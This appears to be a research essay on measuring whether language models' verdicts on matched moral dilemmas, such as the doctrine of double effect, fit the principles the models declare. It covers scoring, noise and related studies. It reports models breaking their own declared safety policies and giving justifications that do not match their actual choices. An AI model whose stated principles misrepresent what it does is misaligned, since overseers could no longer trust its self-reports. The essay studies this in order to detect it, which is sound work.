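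A model can answer correctly and still deny that Evan uses the death as a means, because of the problem of closeness. On what McMahan calls the narrow conception, an agent intends only what the plan strictly requires. Jonathan Bennett argued that even the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. McMahan warns that the narrow conception makes the traditional doctrine almost limitlessly permissive, since hardly any plan strictly requires a death. A model that reasons this way would class the victim's death as a side effect, although Quinn's version of the doctrine would still count against Evan. So the tester also has to ask whether the model's principle covers only deaths that the agent needs or any use of a person that kills them.

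The table below shows how a model's answers change what strict double effect predicts.

| How the model classes the two harms | If five lives are enough to justify killing one as a side effect | If five lives are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Evan's a means, Dennis's a side effect | Forbid Evan's act and permit Dennis's | Forbid both |
| Both side effects | Permit both | Forbid both |
| Both means | Forbid both | Forbid both |
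| Evan's a side effect, Dennis's a means | Permit Evan's act and forbid Dennis's | Forbid both |

The narrow conception produces the second row. The third could come from a model that detects the man's fall in Dennis's story and takes it for part of the plan. No side in the philosophical dispute classifies the harms as in the last row, so a model that does has almost certainly misread at least one of the stories.

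### How much good is enough?

The columns of that table depend on a judgment about proportionality that the doctrine leaves open. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that the proportionality condition is vague because it requires only that the good outweigh the harm or that the agent have sufficient reason. When Govindarajulu and Bringsjord programmed the doctrine, they had to choose a threshold. They counted each death as −1 and permitted an act only if its net benefit exceeded 0.5. Saving two people and killing one had a net benefit of 1, so it met this condition whether the agent switched a trolley or pushed a man in front of it. The verdicts differed only because pushing the man used him as a means. With a threshold of 1 or more, the program would have forbidden both acts.

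A model's thresholds have to come from the model. It is better to ask for them in general terms, away from any story: how many lives an act would have to save to justify killing one person as a side effect, and how many to justify killing one as a means. Asking whether saving five lives justifies killing one person as a side effect is almost the same as asking for a verdict on Dennis, so a "yes" to both would show only that the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded. The answers to the general questions fix *s* and *m* for every later story about killing one to save several, so a comparative declaration yields predictions as definite as a strict one. For example, a model that answers 3 and 100 should forbid both acts when two lives are at stake, permit Dennis's but forbid Evan's when five are, and permit both when 500 are.

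Models may not have such exact thresholds, and an answer of 100 may mean only "a lot". Instead of relying on that number, the tester can present the same pair with 2, 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 lives at stake and note where the model's verdict changes in each case. Comparative double effect predicts that the verdict changes at a higher number in the means case than in the other case. Strict double effect predicts that it never changes in the means case, and the no-difference view predicts that it changes at the same number in both. This method works only for goods that come in amounts, so it would be hard to use for a promise or somebody's privacy.

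A tester can settle other doubts about proportionality better in the story than with further questions. A model might forbid Dennis's act because he could have shouted a warning. A model that holds the no-difference view might forbid only Evan's act because one man's body seems unlikely to stop a boxcar, which would make the outcomes unequal. The tester can say in the story that there is no time for a warning and that the plan is certain to work. The experiments by Greene and colleagues included a control for people's real-world expectations about unrealistic dilemmas.

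### Discriminating pairs

A matched pair is discriminating if double effect and the no-difference view predict different patterns of verdicts for it. Only such pairs help tell the two principles apart. Evan and Dennis form a discriminating pair for a model that classes the harms as most people do, and for which five lives are enough to justify Dennis's act but not Evan's. If a model requires ten lives even for a side effect, the same pair can't distinguish the principles, because both predict that the model forbids both acts. Under comparative double effect, a pair can also fail to discriminate because the stakes are too high. With a million lives at stake, a model that permits both acts may hold either principle.

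The Evan and Dennis pair separates double effect from the no-difference view, but not from the view that diverting a threat is easier to justify. To separate it from the second view, the tester needs a pair in which both agents divert the boxcar. This pair can be modeled on Judith Jarvis Thomson's loop case, in which the side track curves back to the main track, so the boxcar will still reach the five people unless something stops it. In one story, the body of a man on the side track stops it. In the other, a heavy weight stops it, and the man is standing in front of the weight. Both agents divert the boxcar and neither touches the man, but only the first agent needs him there. A model that objects only to putting people in the way of a threat should give both stories the same verdict, whereas strict double effect predicts different ones.

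### Asking in separate conversations

For each pair, the tester collects two verdicts and two classifications, in addition to the thresholds and the declaration. Each should come from its own fresh conversation, for the same reason as the declaration. Mittal kept stated policies out of the conversations that tested behaviour, and the case for separating verdicts from classifications is stronger because a moral verdict can influence how somebody describes an act.

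Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that an agent brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as the "side effect effect" and gives the example of an agent who turns a trolley towards a workman. If he does it to spare a rare wildflower, people may say that he intended the workman's death. If he does it to save five other workmen, they may call the death a side effect, although the death doesn't help him achieve his goal in either case. A model that has just condemned Evan could similarly be more inclined to class the harm as a means, and its principle would then seem to explain a verdict that the model had reached before applying it.

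The influence may also run the other way. According to Cushman and Young (2011), the distinction between means and side effects affects people's non-moral understanding of a case, which helps to produce their moral judgments. If the same is true of models, asking about the harm just before asking for a verdict could draw attention to a feature the model would otherwise have ignored. Asking the two questions in separate conversations keeps each answer from affecting the other. A model may still form a view of Evan's act while it answers a question about the causal role of the harm, so the factual question about removing the man is safer than asking what Evan intended.

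Madur's results give another reason not to collect everything at once. Switching on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, changed the ethical framework it claimed on 9% to 19% of the scenarios and its verdict on only 1% to 9%. The claimed framework changed more often than the verdict in all five models, so it seems to be the less settled of the two, even when the model gives both in one reply.

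Even with separate conversations, asking a model too many questions can make it impossible for it to fail. The table for strict double effect contains all four possible patterns of verdicts, so a tester who saw the verdicts first could keep asking about means and proportionality until the answers fitted them. The tester should therefore work out the predictions before seeing any verdicts and use the same thresholds for every pair. It also helps to make a second set of predictions from the tester's own classification of each harm, and to report how many predictions change when the model's classification is used instead.

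If many pairs change, the tester should look at how they change. A model might declare strict double effect, read "means" so narrowly that it classes every harm as a side effect, and permit every act that saves enough lives. Its verdicts would then match both its declared principle and the no-difference view on every pair, since no pair distinguishes the two for a model that never classes a harm as a means.

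## Turning matches and mismatches into a score

Once the tester has a prediction for each matched pair, most of the scoring is counting. A pair is scorable if the model's declared principle, together with its thresholds and its classification of the harms, predicts something about the two verdicts. The score is

consistency = (scorable pairs whose verdicts fit the prediction) / (all scorable pairs)

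and the tester should report beside it

unscored share = (pairs with no prediction) / (all pairs).

Mittal scored safety policies with the same kind of fraction. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score of the four models, 0.800, but stated no testable policy for 13 of the 45 categories of request. Mittal also calculated a penalised score by multiplying the first one by the share of categories that had a testable policy. This lowered o4-mini's score to 0.568, close to GPT-4.1's 0.545. But o4-mini mostly kept to the policies it stated, while GPT-4.1 stated one for every category and often broke it. Reporting the original score and the share of categories left unscored as separate figures preserves this difference.

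A model may also refuse to give a verdict on one of the cases in a pair. The tester should count these pairs separately from the pairs with no prediction, because a model that refuses only the difficult cases can avoid most of its mismatches.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a model judges 40 matched pairs, all of them scorable. For 30 pairs, it has said that the good is large enough to justify the harm as a side effect. It permits the side-effect case and forbids the means case in 24 of these, and permits both in the other 6. For the remaining 10 pairs, it has said that the good is too small, and it forbids both acts.

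| Scoring method | All 40 pairs | The 30 discriminating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Must-differ rule | 60% | 80% |
| Must-match rule | 40% | 20% |
| Model declared strict double effect | 85% | 80% |
| Model declared the no-difference view | 40% | 20% |

The 10 pairs in which the model forbids both acts are consistent with strict double effect, so if the model declared that principle, it scores 85% over all pairs, compared with 60% under the must-differ rule. If it declared the no-difference view, the same verdicts score 40%.

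The 10 low-stakes pairs fit either principle, so they are weak evidence of which one the model follows. If the tester added 60 more of them and the model forbade both acts every time, the score over all pairs would rise to 94% for strict double effect and 76% for the no-difference view. The scores on the 30 discriminating pairs would stay at 80% and 20%, so the tester should report those pairs separately.

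The score over all pairs is still useful. On every discriminating pair, strict double effect permits the side effect and forbids the means, so the model could score 80% by always giving those verdicts, without considering how much good is at stake. The low-stakes pairs test whether it also forbids harmful side effects when the good is too small.

### Models that always give the same answer

A model that answers "permissible" to every case may have ignored the stories altogether, but it will score 100% on the discriminating pairs if it declared the no-difference view and 0% if it declared strict double effect. A model that always answers "impermissible" gets the same scores if the tester only checks whether the two verdicts in each pair match each other.

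The tester can catch the second model by checking its verdicts against its own thresholds. By those thresholds, the good was large enough in these pairs, so on the no-difference view the model should have permitted both acts. This check does not catch the model that always answers "permissible". To catch that one, the test needs some cases with obvious answers, such as a lever that kills one person and saves nobody, and a lever that saves five people and harms nobody. If a model gives the same verdict on both levers, its matching verdicts elsewhere are not evidence for the no-difference view.

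Milder versions of this problem are common. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten recent models in 1.35 million trials, asking in some whether the model approved of an act and in others whether it opposed it. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model endorses the act when endorsing it means answering "yes", and *p*₋ the probability when endorsing it means answering "no". Then

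stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

bias = *p*₊ − *p*₋

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. A model that endorses the act 90% of the time in the first form and 50% in the second has a stance of 0.4 and a bias of 0.4 towards "yes". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had an average bias of −0.91, so it answered "no" to nearly every question.

Reversing the question does not expose every bias. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had a bias of only −0.08 on this measure. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied their order and meaning, the model leaned by 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. A model with this tendency will more often call an act permissible when asked whether it is permissible. That makes its two verdicts in a pair more alike, which raises its score if it declared the no-difference view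 and lowers it if it declared strict double effect.

Huang found the bias strongest on dilemmas where the model had no clear preference, so it will distort verdicts most on pairs near the model's thresholds. One remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model record it. Two judge models from different families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 such responses, and they agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored. Testers could collect verdicts on matched pairs in the same way.

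### Random errors

A model with a settled view may still give a stray answer. Suppose each yes or no flips at random 10% of the time. If the model judges two cases alike, its recorded verdicts will differ whenever exactly one of them flips, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. A model that holds the no-difference view and applies it perfectly apart from these flips would therefore score about 82%. One that applies strict double effect equally well would score about 81% on discriminating pairs, because a match requires that neither answer flip.

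The 80% in the invented example is thus about what a faithful believer in double effect would score with this much noise, but the direction of the mismatches suggests that noise is not the full explanation. If errors are equally common in both kinds of case, a flip is as likely to make the model forbid both acts as to make it permit both. In the example, the model permitted both acts in all six mismatched pairs, and six random errors would all fall on the same side about 3% of the time.

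To measure the error rate, the tester can ask about each case more than once. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) uses this method for people choosing between gambles. If each answer has an independent probability *e* of misreporting the person's true preference, two answers to the same question will disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Disagreement on 32% of repeated questions therefore implies an error rate of 20%.

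They illustrate it with invented participants who each face 20 rounds of choices, with two chances in each round to break a basic rule of rational choice. Jane breaks the rule 13 times out of 40 and Joe 12 times, so they look about equally irrational. But Jane's two answers disagree in 9 rounds, which implies an error rate of 34%. At that rate, someone who never truly prefers the worse gamble would still break the rule twice in the same round about 2.3 times, and Jane did so twice. Joe's answers disagree in only 4 rounds, so his error rate is about 11%. He broke the rule twice in the same round 4 times, and errors alone would produce only about 0.3 such rounds. Joe therefore does prefer the worse gamble in some rounds, while Jane may only be making errors. Likewise, a tester should check whether a model's mismatches recur on the same pairs.

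Errors may also be more common in one direction than the other. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum had 220 people judge each choice four times and fitted a model with two error terms for each choice instead of one. A language model might be more likely to mistakenly permit a means case than to mistakenly forbid a side-effect case. If so, the one-sided mismatches in the example could still be noise.

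Taking the majority of several answers to each case removes much of the noise. The table shows how often two truly identical verdicts would still appear to differ.

| Answers per case | If 10% of answers flip | If 30% of answers flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 42% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 34% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 15 | under 0.01% | 9.5% |

Three answers per case are often enough for a model that rarely wavers, but not for cases where it is nearly undecided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found the most instability in the more ambiguous stories, so the tester should estimate the error rate separately for each case. If the answers are still close to evenly split after 15 samples, it is better to call the verdict unsettled and add the pair to the unscored share than to let a bare majority decide.

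The table assumes that errors are independent, so that a majority vote can cancel them, but a vote cannot cancel an error that the wording produces every time. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". So the tester should spread the 15 answers over several versions of the question, as with the declaration, and use the same versions for both cases in a pair.

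### How precise the score is

A score based on 30 pairs is only a rough estimate of how the model would do on other pairs of the same kind. The standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* from *n* items is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 66% to 94% for 24 fits out of 30. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated data and found it unreliable for small tests. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. This would happen with a model that gives every case the same answer.

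For independent items they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The confidence interval for 24 fits out of 30 is 63% to 90%, and for 30 out of 30 it is 89% to 100%. If the model in the example had declared the no-difference view, its score would be 20%, with an interval of 10% to 37%. Thirty pairs are therefore enough to distinguish a score of 80% from one of 20%, but not from one of 70%.

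In these formulas *n* is the number of pairs, however many answers the tester collects for each. Huang had 1.35 million trials but calculated intervals by resampling the dilemmas, and no comparison had more than eighteen of them. More answers make the verdict on each pair more certain, but they give no information about pairs that the tester did not write.

Even the number of pairs can be misleading if many of them are variations on the same story. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors that allow for groups of related questions can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. If the 30 pairs consist of five versions each of six stories, and the model treats all versions of a story alike, the test has only six independent results. Five fits out of six would give a Wilson interval of 44% to 97%, which is too wide to support any conclusion about the model's consistency.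 Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for related questions is also unreliable in small tests and suggest a Bayesian model of the groups instead, but writing more stories is simpler.

A tester comparing two models should give both the same pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that comparing models on the same questions and averaging over repeated answers lets testers detect differences several times smaller.

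### Ratings and tolerance

Ratings can show a difference that yes-or-no verdicts miss, but two sets of ratings will almost never agree exactly, so the tester needs a tolerance, *t*. Let *g* be the model's average rating of the side-effect case minus its average rating of the means case, on a scale where higher is more permissible. The no-difference view predicts that *g* lies between −*t* and *t*, and comparative double effect predicts that *g* is greater than *t*.

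Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, which tests whether models' probabilities for future events obey the laws of logic. A model that gives a candidate a 48% chance in one run and 50% in the next is not badly flawed. They therefore counted violations only above a threshold, which they set so that giving an event 50% and its opposite 60% would just qualify. They acknowledge that they had to pick some threshold.

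The choice of tolerance can greatly change the score. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) rotated and mirrored chess positions without pawns, which should not affect who is winning, and asked the chess engine Leela to evaluate each version on a scale from −1 to 1. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, by more than 0.25 in 0.6%, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A tester of moral verdicts should therefore report the score at several tolerances.

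The main tolerance should come from the noise in the model's own ratings. If a model's ratings of a single case have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a seven-point scale, the average of 15 ratings has a standard error of about 0.15, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.22. A tolerance of two standard errors, 0.44, would be narrow enough to detect the half-point gap in people's ratings of Evan and Dennis, but not the smaller gaps in most of the other pairs that Cushman and colleagues tested. With 60 ratings per case, the tolerance falls to 0.22. Since comparative double effect predicts a gap in the same direction for every pair, the tester can also average the gaps over all pairs, which may reveal a difference too small to detect in any single pair.

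The form of the question affects ratings less than yes-or-no answers, but it still affects them. Huang asked for ratings in 24 equivalent forms, with different scales and wordings, and the estimates of a model's stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same proportion of a seven-point scale would be 0.3 to 0.6 points, about as large as the gap between Evan and Dennis. The tester should therefore compare ratings only when both cases used the same form.

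### Scoring against principles the model did not declare

A score of 80% for the declared principle means less if a principle the model never mentioned fits the verdicts equally well. As a control, the tester can score the same verdicts against each rival principle from the previous section, such as that physical contact matters or that diverting a threat is easier to justify.

Suppose, to continue the invented example, that only the side-effect agent diverts an existing threat in 26 of the 30 discriminating pairs, and that both agents do in the other four. A rival principle that considers whether an agent diverts a threat, and not whether harm is a means, would give the two acts different verdicts in each of the 26 pairs and the same verdict in each of the four. If those four are among the six pairs in which the model permitted both acts, the rival principle fits 28 of the 30 pairs (93%),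 while the declared principle fits 24 (80%). The two principles predict different verdicts for only four pairs, so the next step is to write more pairs that separate them, such as the one based on Thomson's loop case.

The tester should choose the rival principles before looking at the verdicts. Someone who tries enough principles will eventually find one that happens to fit the verdicts better than the declared one, especially if the principles tried have many exceptions.

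Another control uses principles declared by other models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did something similar with explanations. They asked a model a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had other models predict its answer to a slightly different question. The predictors tried once without the first model's explanation of its original answer and once with it. The gain was

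(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

so that 0 means the explanation didn't help and 1 means that it made every prediction correct. On average, models' explanations achieved gains of 11% to 37%, though only 6% on moral dilemmas about car accidents.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation still helped more, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so another model's explanation provided most of the gain. Similarly, a declared principle could fit a model's verdicts because most models draw the line between Evan and Dennis in the same place. If a model's verdicts fit other models' declarations as well as its own, we learn little about that model in particular from a high score. Checking this by swapping declarations requires models that declare different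 principles, since swapping identical ones changes nothing.

Randomness in a model's answers also limits how well any principle can predict them. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest gain possible for someone who always knew a model's most likely answer. This maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which reached 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, which reached 34.9%. A tester can calculate a similar ceiling from the error rates and compare the score with that instead of 100%.

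### What a mismatch can mean

A pair of verdicts may not fit the prediction for four main reasons. The model may have given a stray answer, responded to some other difference between the stories, or misapplied its principle. Or it may not use that principle to judge cases at all.

A tester can check whether a mismatch came from a stray answer by asking the question again several times, in different wordings. A mismatch that disappears was probably noise, but one that recurs needs another explanation.

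To find out whether the stories differ in some other relevant way, the tester has to rewrite them. One common difference is evitability, meaning whether the victim would have escaped harm if the agent had done nothing. In the regressions of Fränken and colleagues, people judged an evitable harm less permissible than an inevitable one, and evitability had a larger effect than making the harm a means (0.24 against 0.09). Suppose a model declares strict double effect but permits a means case in which the victim was about to die anyway. The tester can write four versions of the story, with the harm as a means or a side effect, and evitable or inevitable. If the model forbids the means case only when the harm is evitable, the original pair was badly matched. The model may also apply an exception it did not mention, so the tester should ask about it and apply the answer to every pair.

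A misapplied principle usually shows up in the model's answers to the factual and classification questions. If the model has misread Evan's story, the tester can add a sentence stating that only the man's body can stop the boxcar, and see whether the verdict changes to fit the principle. If the model answers that the man's body is needed and still permits the act, the tester should check the model's thresholds before blaming the principle.

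The remaining possibility is that the model does not follow the principle it declared. Mayne and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Only the sex of the victims had changed, which the stated principle ignores, and the principle is easy to apply. That leaves noise or an unstated principle, such as sparing women. Asking both questions repeatedly would distinguish the two.

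The evidence that a model does not follow its declared principle of double effect is strongest when mismatches persist after the tester repeats the cases, rewrites them and asks factual questions about them, and when a rival principle predicts the model's verdicts on new pairs. Even then, the declared principle may have some influence on the verdicts, and a good fit would not prove that it does. To find out whether it does, the tester has to change the principle and see whether the verdicts change too.

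All these checks should cover the pairs that fit as well as the ones that don't. Suppose the tester in the invented example checks only the six mismatches and discards four because the stories in each pair also differ in some other way. The score rises from 80% to 92%, but some of the 24 pairs that fit may have the same fault and fit only because of it.

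## How often models' verdicts have matched what they declare

Nobody seems to have run the whole test on double effect yet. A search of arXiv, the main repository of AI preprints, found no study that asks models whether it matters that a harm is a means or a side effect and then scores their verdicts on matched pairs against their answers, though one search can easily miss a study. The closest work it found was by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, who programmed the doctrine and proposed adding a layer to an existing AI system to verify that it complies with double effect. That layer applies a principle the researchers chose, so it would report violations by a system that held that the distinction makes no difference and followed that view perfectly.

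Other researchers have carried out parts of the test. Mittal compared models' behaviour with the models' own declared policies, but those policies were about refusing harmful requests. Fränken and colleagues collected verdicts on means cases and side-effect cases without asking for a principle. Several other studies compare models' general moral values with their judgments of particular cases, but the studies' measures of agreement have serious weaknesses.

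### An audit of declared safety policies

Mittal's audit, published in April 2026, is the most complete version of the method so far. For each of 45 categories of harmful request, such as threats or copyright infringement, a model answered five questions in a fresh conversation. It said whether it refuses such requests by default, when it refuses, when it complies, and whether a request's phrasing changes its response. It then summed up its policy in one sentence, after a warning that a test would follow. Another model classified each policy as absolute, conditional, adaptive or opaque, the four types described earlier.

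Mittal then sent 11,874 prompts to each of four models, for a total of 47,496 observations. Most of the prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 plainly harmful requests and 9,000 rewordings of them, such as versions in slang, dialect or other languages. The rest came from two sets that include harmless requests that look dangerous. Each observation was the majority result of three responses.

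| Model | Absolute policies (of 45) | Opaque policies (of 45) | Self-consistency | Refused original SORRY-Bench requests | Refused reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

Models often broke even the simplest policies. All four declared that they refuse every request about poisoning animals, but their scores in that category ranged from 0.21 for Llama to 0.72 for OpenAI's o4-mini. For DeepSeek and Llama, 87% of mismatches were cases in which the model had declared an absolute policy and then complied with the request. For 13 categories (29%), o4-mini refused to describe its policy. When asked about hate speech, for example, it replied only that it could not share that.

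The scores are a poor guide to how closely each model follows its own policy, because they depend heavily on how often it refuses. All 14,072 mismatches came from SORRY-Bench. On its original requests, every type of testable policy predicts a refusal, so a model that refused everything would score 1.000 there whatever it had declared. Such a model would resemble one that answers "impermissible" to every dilemma. o4-mini came close to refusing everything, including 100% of the prompts in OR-Bench, which seem toxic but are harmless. The cloud service that hosted the models blocked some prompts before o4-mini could answer, and Mittal counted those as refusals too.

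GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek and Llama is also doubtful. Most of its policies were adaptive (dependent on phrasing), and Mittal seems to have scored these on only the ten original requests in each category. For threats, where GPT-4.1 declared an absolute policy, the score covers 207 requests, nearly all of them rewordings. GPT-4.1 refused reworded requests far less often than original ones, so leaving out the rewordings raised its score. On absolute policies alone, the three scores are much closer, at 0.324 for GPT-4.1, 0.264 for DeepSeek and 0.214 for Llama. A double-effect test could go wrong in the same way if a model with a vague principle faced fewer or easier pairs than a model with a strict one.

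DeepSeek-V3.1 sorted the policies and settled unclear responses. Mittal describes it as external to the models under evaluation, but it was one of the four. This seems to have done little harm. When GPT-4o also sorted all 180 policies, its classifications matched DeepSeek's on 86.7% of them, including 43 of the 45 policies that came from DeepSeek itself. Most of the disagreements were over o4-mini's policies. GPT-4o classified 13 of them as opaque where DeepSeek had classified them as absolute, which would roughly double the share of categories for which o4-mini has no usable policy.

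Some mismatches may come from how the benchmark classifies requests, as with DeepSeek's post about Hinduism. GPT-4.1 declared that it refuses all requests for help with burglary, then advised a user who wanted to persuade a neighbour that part of the neighbour's yard belonged to the user. Such persuasion is dishonest, but a model could reasonably deny that it is burglary. Mittal checked by hand whether requests fit their categories, but only in the five lowest-scoring categories.

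The four audited models declared the same type of policy in only 5 of the 45 categories. If models disagree as much about double effect, their declarations will differ enough for a tester to check whether a model's verdicts fit its own principle better than they fit another model's.

### Matched pairs without a declaration

Fränken and colleagues supplied the other half of the test, a set of 400 stories called OffTheRails. They wanted dilemmas that were more varied than trolley problems but just as controlled, so they started from diagrams of cause and effect. In a means case, the act causes the harm and the harm brings about the good. In a side-effect case, the act causes the harm and the good separately. GPT-4 turned the diagrams into 50 scenarios, each with eight versions. The versions varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable or inevitable, and whether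 the agent caused it or failed to stop somebody else from causing it.

The researchers collected ratings for only ten of the scenarios. In the first experiment, 80 people rated how good or bad the outcomes were, and their ratings showed no credible difference between the means and side-effect versions. This check is useful because a harm that sounds worse in the means version could produce a gap in verdicts unrelated to double effect. In the second experiment, 100 people rated whether each act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. Its stories involved only mild harms and mild benefits, because earlier work had shown that severe harm can mask other effects.

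Making the harm a means lowered people's permissibility ratings by 0.09 (95% credible interval 0.03 to 0.16) and raised their intention ratings by 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27). The ratings of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 shifted in the same directions. The paper plots the models' ratings but gives no number for the size of their shift.

The small effect may be partly due to the stories. In one, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park. The means version states that, as a means to improving the facilities, the renovation requires depriving residents of the park for a while, which disappoints them. But the renovation would have worked just as well if nobody had been using the park, so the harm is a side effect by the factual test that separates Evan from Dennis. Fränken and colleagues suggest other explanations for the small effect, such as the variety of the situations and the chance that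 readers imagine someone else renovating the park if Noor doesn't.

The models' answers about intention were less useful than their verdicts. When asked about intention, the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating, and the two models' intention ratings correlated at only 0.30, compared with 0.63 for permissibility. This is another reason to ask a model what would have happened without the victim instead of what the agent intended.

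These ratings can't be scored for conditional consistency because nobody asked GPT-4 or Claude 2.1 which principle it held. A lower average rating for means cases fits a model that declares comparative double effect but counts against one that declares the no-difference view. The eight versions of each story contain four matched pairs, so the ten stories already provide 40 pairs with human ratings for comparison. To complete the design, a tester would only need to ask the model for its principle in a separate conversation and replace stories like Noor's. With ten stories, though, the result would still be imprecise.

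### General values and particular judgments

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared models' abstract values with their concrete judgments. It used two instruments from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant each concern is to deciding what is right or wrong. In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, they rate how wrong particular acts are, such as copying a classmate's answers in an exam, on a scale from 1 to 5.

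Nunes and colleagues gave each model the questionnaire and the vignettes 200 times, half the time with the questionnaire first. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 produced too few usable answers, so the analysis covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. For each group of vignettes, the researchers used a regression to predict the model's wrongness ratings from its questionnaire scores. In people, the questionnaire explains between 17% and 38% of the variation in the ratings, and the score for the relevant moral concern always helps to predict them. In the two models, the questionnaire explained less than 8% in most of the regressions and about 10% at best. The researchers concluded that the models behaved as hypocrites.

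The conclusion does not follow from the regressions. With human participants, a regression compares different people, and someone who cares a lot about purity tends to condemn impure acts more than someone who doesn't. With a model, it compares repeated runs of the same system, which differ mainly by chance. A model that gives fairness the highest score in every run and always rates cheating as extremely wrong is consistent, but its questionnaire scores never vary, so they cannot explain any variation in its ratings. Claude 2.1 was close to this. Its answer to each of the 30 items was identical across the 99 usable runs where the questionnaire came first.

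Nunes and colleagues describe a real contradiction, in which someone calls fairness highly relevant and then rates copying in an exam as not wrong at all. Counting such answers would have been a better test, but it would have required a rule, set in advance, for how wrong a person with a given fairness score should consider cheating. Declarations about double effect are easier to test, since they often predict the pattern of two verdicts without such a rule.

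Gu and colleagues used a design closer to the double-effect test, asking general questions and presenting concrete choices in separate conversations. They wrote 23 general questions on subjects including morality, risk and fairness, added ten paraphrases of each, and paired them with 124 concrete prompts. Only four of the general questions and 24 of the concrete prompts were about morality. The comparison covered GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which usually stayed neutral.

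They measured the gap between the two in two ways. The simpler measure, the absolute deviation, is

*D* = |*P*(principle in concrete choices) − *P*(principle in general answers)|

where each *P* is the share of answers that favour the principle the model endorsed most often. If a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 wordings and follows it in 5 of 10 concrete cases, the deviation is |0.5 − 0.818| = 0.318. Over all subjects, the average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. For the moral questions it was 0.241 and 0.423. The other measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Over all subjects it averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini.

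These numbers do not measure how often the models broke their principles. A model that endorses a principle in 8 of 11 wordings and follows it in every case has a deviation of 0.27, which is worse than GPT-4.1's average on moral questions. A model that endorses a principle 55% of the time and follows it 55% of the time has a deviation of 0, even though it breaks the principle in 45% of cases. A tester can avoid both problems by first deciding whether the model has a stable declaration, then counting the verdicts that fit it.

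Some of the concrete prompts also do not test the principle they are paired with. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. When asked why a colleague who contributes 5% less than others insists on equal bonuses, it chose the explanation that he wants more money. When the prompt put GPT-4.1 in the colleague's position, it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure. Gu and colleagues counted this as a departure from the principle. The answers do look self-serving, but a principle about fair pay has no bearing on why someone asks for an equal bonus. The moral dilemmas they describe are limited in a different way. The number of victims and the certainty of the harm vary, but whether the harm is a means does not.

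### Reasons and stances within an answer

Two studies from 2026 looked for inconsistency within models' answers, without first asking the models to state a principle. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a doctor who must decide whether to tell a patient the truth. A judge model assigned each answer to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Reasoning at the lowest stages appeals to punishment and self-interest, at the middle stages to social expectations and rules, and at the highest to abstract ethical principles. The judge placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, whereas about half of adults reason at stage 4.

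The researchers then compared the stage of each justification with the action the model chose. The association was fairly strong, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models repeatedly gave high-stage reasons for choices that their analysis associated with lower stages, a pattern the researchers call moral decoupling. It was most pronounced in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and least pronounced in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two models trained to reason at length before answering.

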